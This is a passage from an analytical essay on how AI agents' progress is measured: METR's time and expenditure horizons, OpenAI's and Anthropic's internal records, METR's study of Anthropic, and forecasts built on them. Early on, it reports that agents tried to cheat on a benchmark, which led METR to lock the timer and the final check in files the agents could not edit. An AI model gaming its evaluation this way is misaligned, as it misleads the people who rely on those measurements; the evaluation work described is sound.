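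An agent with an expenditure horizon equal to the cost of a month's work might still fail at a single project that takes a month, so the measure may not remove the need for month-long baselines. A work month costs about $25,000 at $150 an hour, so the agent would have to find a 10% speed-up for $25,000. People reached the speedrun's records through many contributions of about a day or two each, often working in parallel. By METR's own rule for time horizons, a month of that work is a series of short tasks.

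The results so far come from one project and one run per model. The method only works on problems where progress is steady, easy to check and measured by a single number, which excludes much of AI research and nearly all of the open-ended work described earlier. It also measures agents working alone, although people who combine their own ideas with an agent's could do better than either people or agents alone.

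METR originally started agents from record 12, but it discarded those runs because Opus 4.7 had learned later records in training and proposed applying them. Agents also tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the final check into files that the agents couldn't edit.

An expenditure horizon exists only while agents' gains level off sooner than people's. If an agent's gains per dollar stay ahead of a person's at every budget, the two curves never cross, and METR would instead report the agent's cost per 1% improvement. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding improvements after thousands of dollars, while the two oldest models had levelled off early. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so nobody has published how close the newest models are to staying ahead of people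 at every budget.

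## Proxies from real work, and the forecasts built on them

AI companies can see how agents handle real work without building a task suite, because their employees give agents work every day. Records of that use include the vague requests, unfamiliar code and faulty tools that benchmarks mostly leave out. But nobody selects the tasks to be comparable from month to month, and outsiders see only what a company chooses to publish.

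### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's research

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how agents perform on real work. For its first report, in September 2026, it used a model-based classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Outcomes are probably easiest to settle for work that a program could check, so the record may over-represent the same kind of task as METR's older suites. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also involved at least one human intervention, whereas time horizons are meant to describe agents working alone.

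The November update counts tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Those four percentages are enough to estimate a rough time horizon for each month. If every task has the length at the middle of its group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer), METR's curve can be drawn through each month's two points. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation assuming that 15% of requests were impossible and shouldn't count.

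| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, all requests | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, all requests | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, 15% impossible | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, 15% impossible | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 months |

The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's agents grew almost as fast as that of the models on METR's chart, which doubles every 3.6 months. Their 80% horizon hardly grew, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than on the shorter ones (2.9-fold), which flattened the curve of success against task length. Impossible requests also lower the 80% horizon, as broken tasks do in a test suite. All four rows are based on two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

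The 2.2-hour horizon in the table is far below METR's trend, which put the best horizon in mid-October at about 53 hours, 24 times as long. An agent with a 53-hour horizon and a slope *b* of 0.6 would pass about 93% of METR's 2.8-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

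A change in the mix of tasks could therefore look like progress. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of what researchers delegate, the agent's overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though it is no better at either kind of job. OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models got better, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. If researchers instead gave better agents harder jobs, the success rate could understate progress.

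### Naam's criticism and the replies to it

Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Google DeepMind published its data when it released Gemini Argon, but Naam notes that they cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

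He compares both figures with horizons that forecasters derive from the ECI, which are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He estimates that the original scenario of *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap comes from the conversion, not from METR's measurements. Multiplying OpenAI's 16 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours, but METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times OpenAI's figure. The comparison is a little unfair to Naam, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, but it shows that his factor of 33 depends on the ECI accurately predicting horizons that nobody has measured.

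METR's estimates are for a newcomer to the project, which could explain the remaining gap. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's 16 minutes are an insider's time, a newcomer would need between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, and METR's 3.1 hours falls inside that range. Naam credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with having warned of this difference, but he takes it to be at most about tenfold, which leaves most of his gap unexplained. OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take, without specifying whether that person knows the code, so outsiders can't determine how much of the gap comes from comparing an insider's time with a newcomer's.

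A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by five doublings or about 18 months at the recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

The table above is a reason for caution about that claim. In the same company's data, the horizon doubles every 19 months at an 80% success rate and every five months at 50%. Assuming that some requests were impossible brings the 80% figure down to seven months. Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and made a similar adjustment, maintains that his conclusions hardly change. But four months of data from one company, whose staff were changing what they delegated, can't establish a slower trend. His claim about the length of the horizon is better supported. An agent with a horizon of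 30 to 40 hours will usually fail if left alone with a week of a researcher's ordinary work.

### Research that Claude "leads" and hours that agents save

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models made the ratings. 80,000 Hours describes the index as the share of research work that Claude does end to end.

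The index doesn't measure how long tasks are, so it can't be converted into a horizon. A quarter of the work could be a few projects that would take people weeks, or thousands of one-hour jobs. The total amount of work may also change. Suppose people do 100 hours of research as before, and Claude adds 35 hours of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. If the index weights work by volume, Claude's share is then 26%, although it has replaced nobody's work.

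The share of work that Claude leads is even harder to extrapolate than a horizon, because a share can't exceed 100%. On a straight line through the February and August figures, Claude would lead half of the work by February 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. On an S-shaped curve through the same points, it would pass half in October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. His forecast is near the straight line, but two data points aren't enough to justify preferring that line to the S-shaped curve.

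To measure how much time agents save their users, METR first ran a randomised trial in which chance decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, and later data suggested that newer models speed them up substantially. But by February 2026 METR considered the trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw results probably understated the speedup. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to define.

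METR therefore began to explore alternatives, including automated analysis of transcripts, the records of coding agents' sessions. Transcripts cover work that people wanted done anyway, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, usually with no timing to check against. Without AI, the person might also have done a smaller version of the task. If an agent helps a researcher build a plotting tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the estimated saving is nine hours. But if the researcher would otherwise have settled for a rough plot that took two hours, the agent saved only one.

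Employees' own impressions are a still weaker measure. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called these answers very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

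Even if the estimated 12-fold speedup were accurate for individuals, the company would speed up by much less. If agents make 55% of the work 12 times faster and don't change the other 45%, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the company moves only about twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warns in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

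### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

The most influential evidence from inside a company is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might slow it down. According to the extracts in thezvi, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, records of spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

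METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's internal index, AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

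If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

METR's figure of 1.9 depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test, three of which Anthropic trained between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also acknowledged that AECI covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might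 have been unusually slow.

Toby Ord attributes part of the gain in scores to Claude Mythos's much larger training run, since such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he finds a pace only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the AECI trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He is right about how METR reached its view, but his reply gives outsiders no new evidence to examine. The economist Karthik Tadepalli partially checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

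Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, and METR accepts that catching up could be the reason. OpenAI's progress somewhat supports this. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The periods overlap, however, and the two indices differ. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) makes the same contrast between the two companies and notes that OpenAI's data were richer.

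METR's time horizons aren't enough to settle the matter. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of index points, a pace 1.9 times as fast should cut the doubling time almost in half. METR's estimates of the doubling time for models released since 2024 were 143 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, and its November estimate across TH1.1 and TH2 was about 110 days. These estimates vary too much with the choice of suite for a change of that size to stand out. The horizons also cover only public models.

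In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact anything in the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

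That trust depends on METR's independence. METR accepts no payment for its work from the AI companies that give it access and free computing, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR's updated policy would now require that person to withdraw. METR also disclosed that no employee held shares in Anthropic. Its conclusion did not clearly favor Anthropic. Anthropic had set a threshold of two years' progress in one year, and in August it reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers and judged that the public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has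 crossed the threshold.

None of this measures how long a task Claude can complete. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. A company could double its pace with agents that reliably complete two-hour tasks, if it had enough of those tasks and enough people to direct the agents.

### Long projects that worked

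Reports of single long projects come closer to the tasks that METR lacks. Porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust took 11 days and covered 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, which is far faster than any engineer writes code. But a port starts from a working program that serves as an exact specification, as in MirrorCode.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a more open-ended case. The researchers asked one agent to design an image-recognition network that could not use the usual method of comparing different parts of a picture. Over about ten weeks, the agent proposed roughly 100 changes one at a time, wrote the code, submitted about 150 training jobs and recorded the results. It kept each change that improved the network and reversed the others. The final design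 did well on small test sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was usable but behind the best networks.

The agent's ten weeks of running time included waiting for training jobs, which typically took two and a half hours and in one case took six days. The project would take a person one work month if each of the 100 changes needed an hour and 40 minutes of attention, or 50 hours if each needed half an hour.

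The agent also had more direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. The record lists nine human interventions, including the opening brief and the decision to stop. When progress stalled, the researchers told the agent to look for structural changes, and later they gave it five example directions. The agent's later proposals included versions of all five. One early change accounted for about 80% of the gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and dozens of later attempts achieved little. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to their rule of keeping only changes that brought immediate improvement. They present the study as a single run and caution against generalising from it.

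Successes like these prove that agents can complete long projects, but estimating a success rate also requires counting the failures. An agent with a two-hour horizon and *b* at 0.6 would complete about 2% of month-long tasks, if METR's curve held at that length. If 50 teams each tried one such project, there would be a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeded, and the successful teams would be the ones likely to announce their results. Developers who want their long projects to count as evidence about horizons would have to list the projects before starting them and report every result.

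### What forecasters do with the proxies

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on time horizons, coding uplift (how much agents speed up programmers) and AI companies' revenue. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the project's forecasters estimated in a February 2026 self-assessment that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they expected artificial general intelligence between 2029 and 2032.

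Their November update moved the dates much closer. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research entirely, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their reasoning appears in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi). The METR report influenced them most, though they drew on many sources. They write that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. That condition matters because most of the evidence behind METR's figure is not public.

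A change from 1.3 to 2 in the speed-up can move a forecast by years because the forecasters expect the speed-up to compound. At a constant factor of two, eight years of progress at the old pace take four years. In a compounding version described by 80,000 Hours, each further two years of old-pace progress takes half as long as the last (12 months, then six, then three, then six weeks), so eight years of progress take less than two. The forecasts therefore depend mostly on whether the acceleration continues, and METR's evidence is weakest on that question. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in that finding.

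Other forecasters reacted to the report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by 15% to 30% in 2026 and now thinks he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz, who found the report unsurprising, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasters are well informed, but several were responding to the same document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

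The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, depends on direct measurement in another way, because only a published horizon can resolve its 2026 questions about time horizons. Suppose the question is whether any model's 50% horizon will exceed 40 hours. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", doesn't settle it. Of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one is below 40 hours (11) and two are above it (71 and over 270). Forecasters therefore have to predict what METR will publish and how it will treat cheating, as well as what agents can do.

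### Where the proxies share a source

Agreement between proxies is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and many of the proxies here are related. METR's 1.9 and the horizons that Todd and the consultant converted all start from AECI, and the converted horizons also depend on METR's old suite. METR produced both the horizons and the Anthropic study that the AI Futures Project relies on, and a METR researcher published a simplified version of the project's timelines model. Anthropic uses its own models to rate its automation, and OpenAI uses a model to classify its tasks. If newer judges are more generous than older ones, both records would show progress that didn't happen.

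Proxies for the same model can imply different amounts of progress. Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on AECI, roughly a month of progress (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it improved greatly on earlier models, including Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal research and didn't train it in a wide range of general skills. If he is right, AECI will track research ability less well as companies build more specialised models for their own use.

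OpenAI's task record is the main proxy that uses neither AECI nor METR's suite, and it gives one of the shortest horizons. But it depends on OpenAI's own classifier and time estimates. OpenAI could test both by having people time themselves on a random sample of the tasks and grade the agents' results without seeing the classifier's ratings. With 100 tasks averaging four hours, at the $150 an hour used earlier, the timing would cost about $60,000, roughly what 25 OpenAI researchers spent on agents in a day in October.
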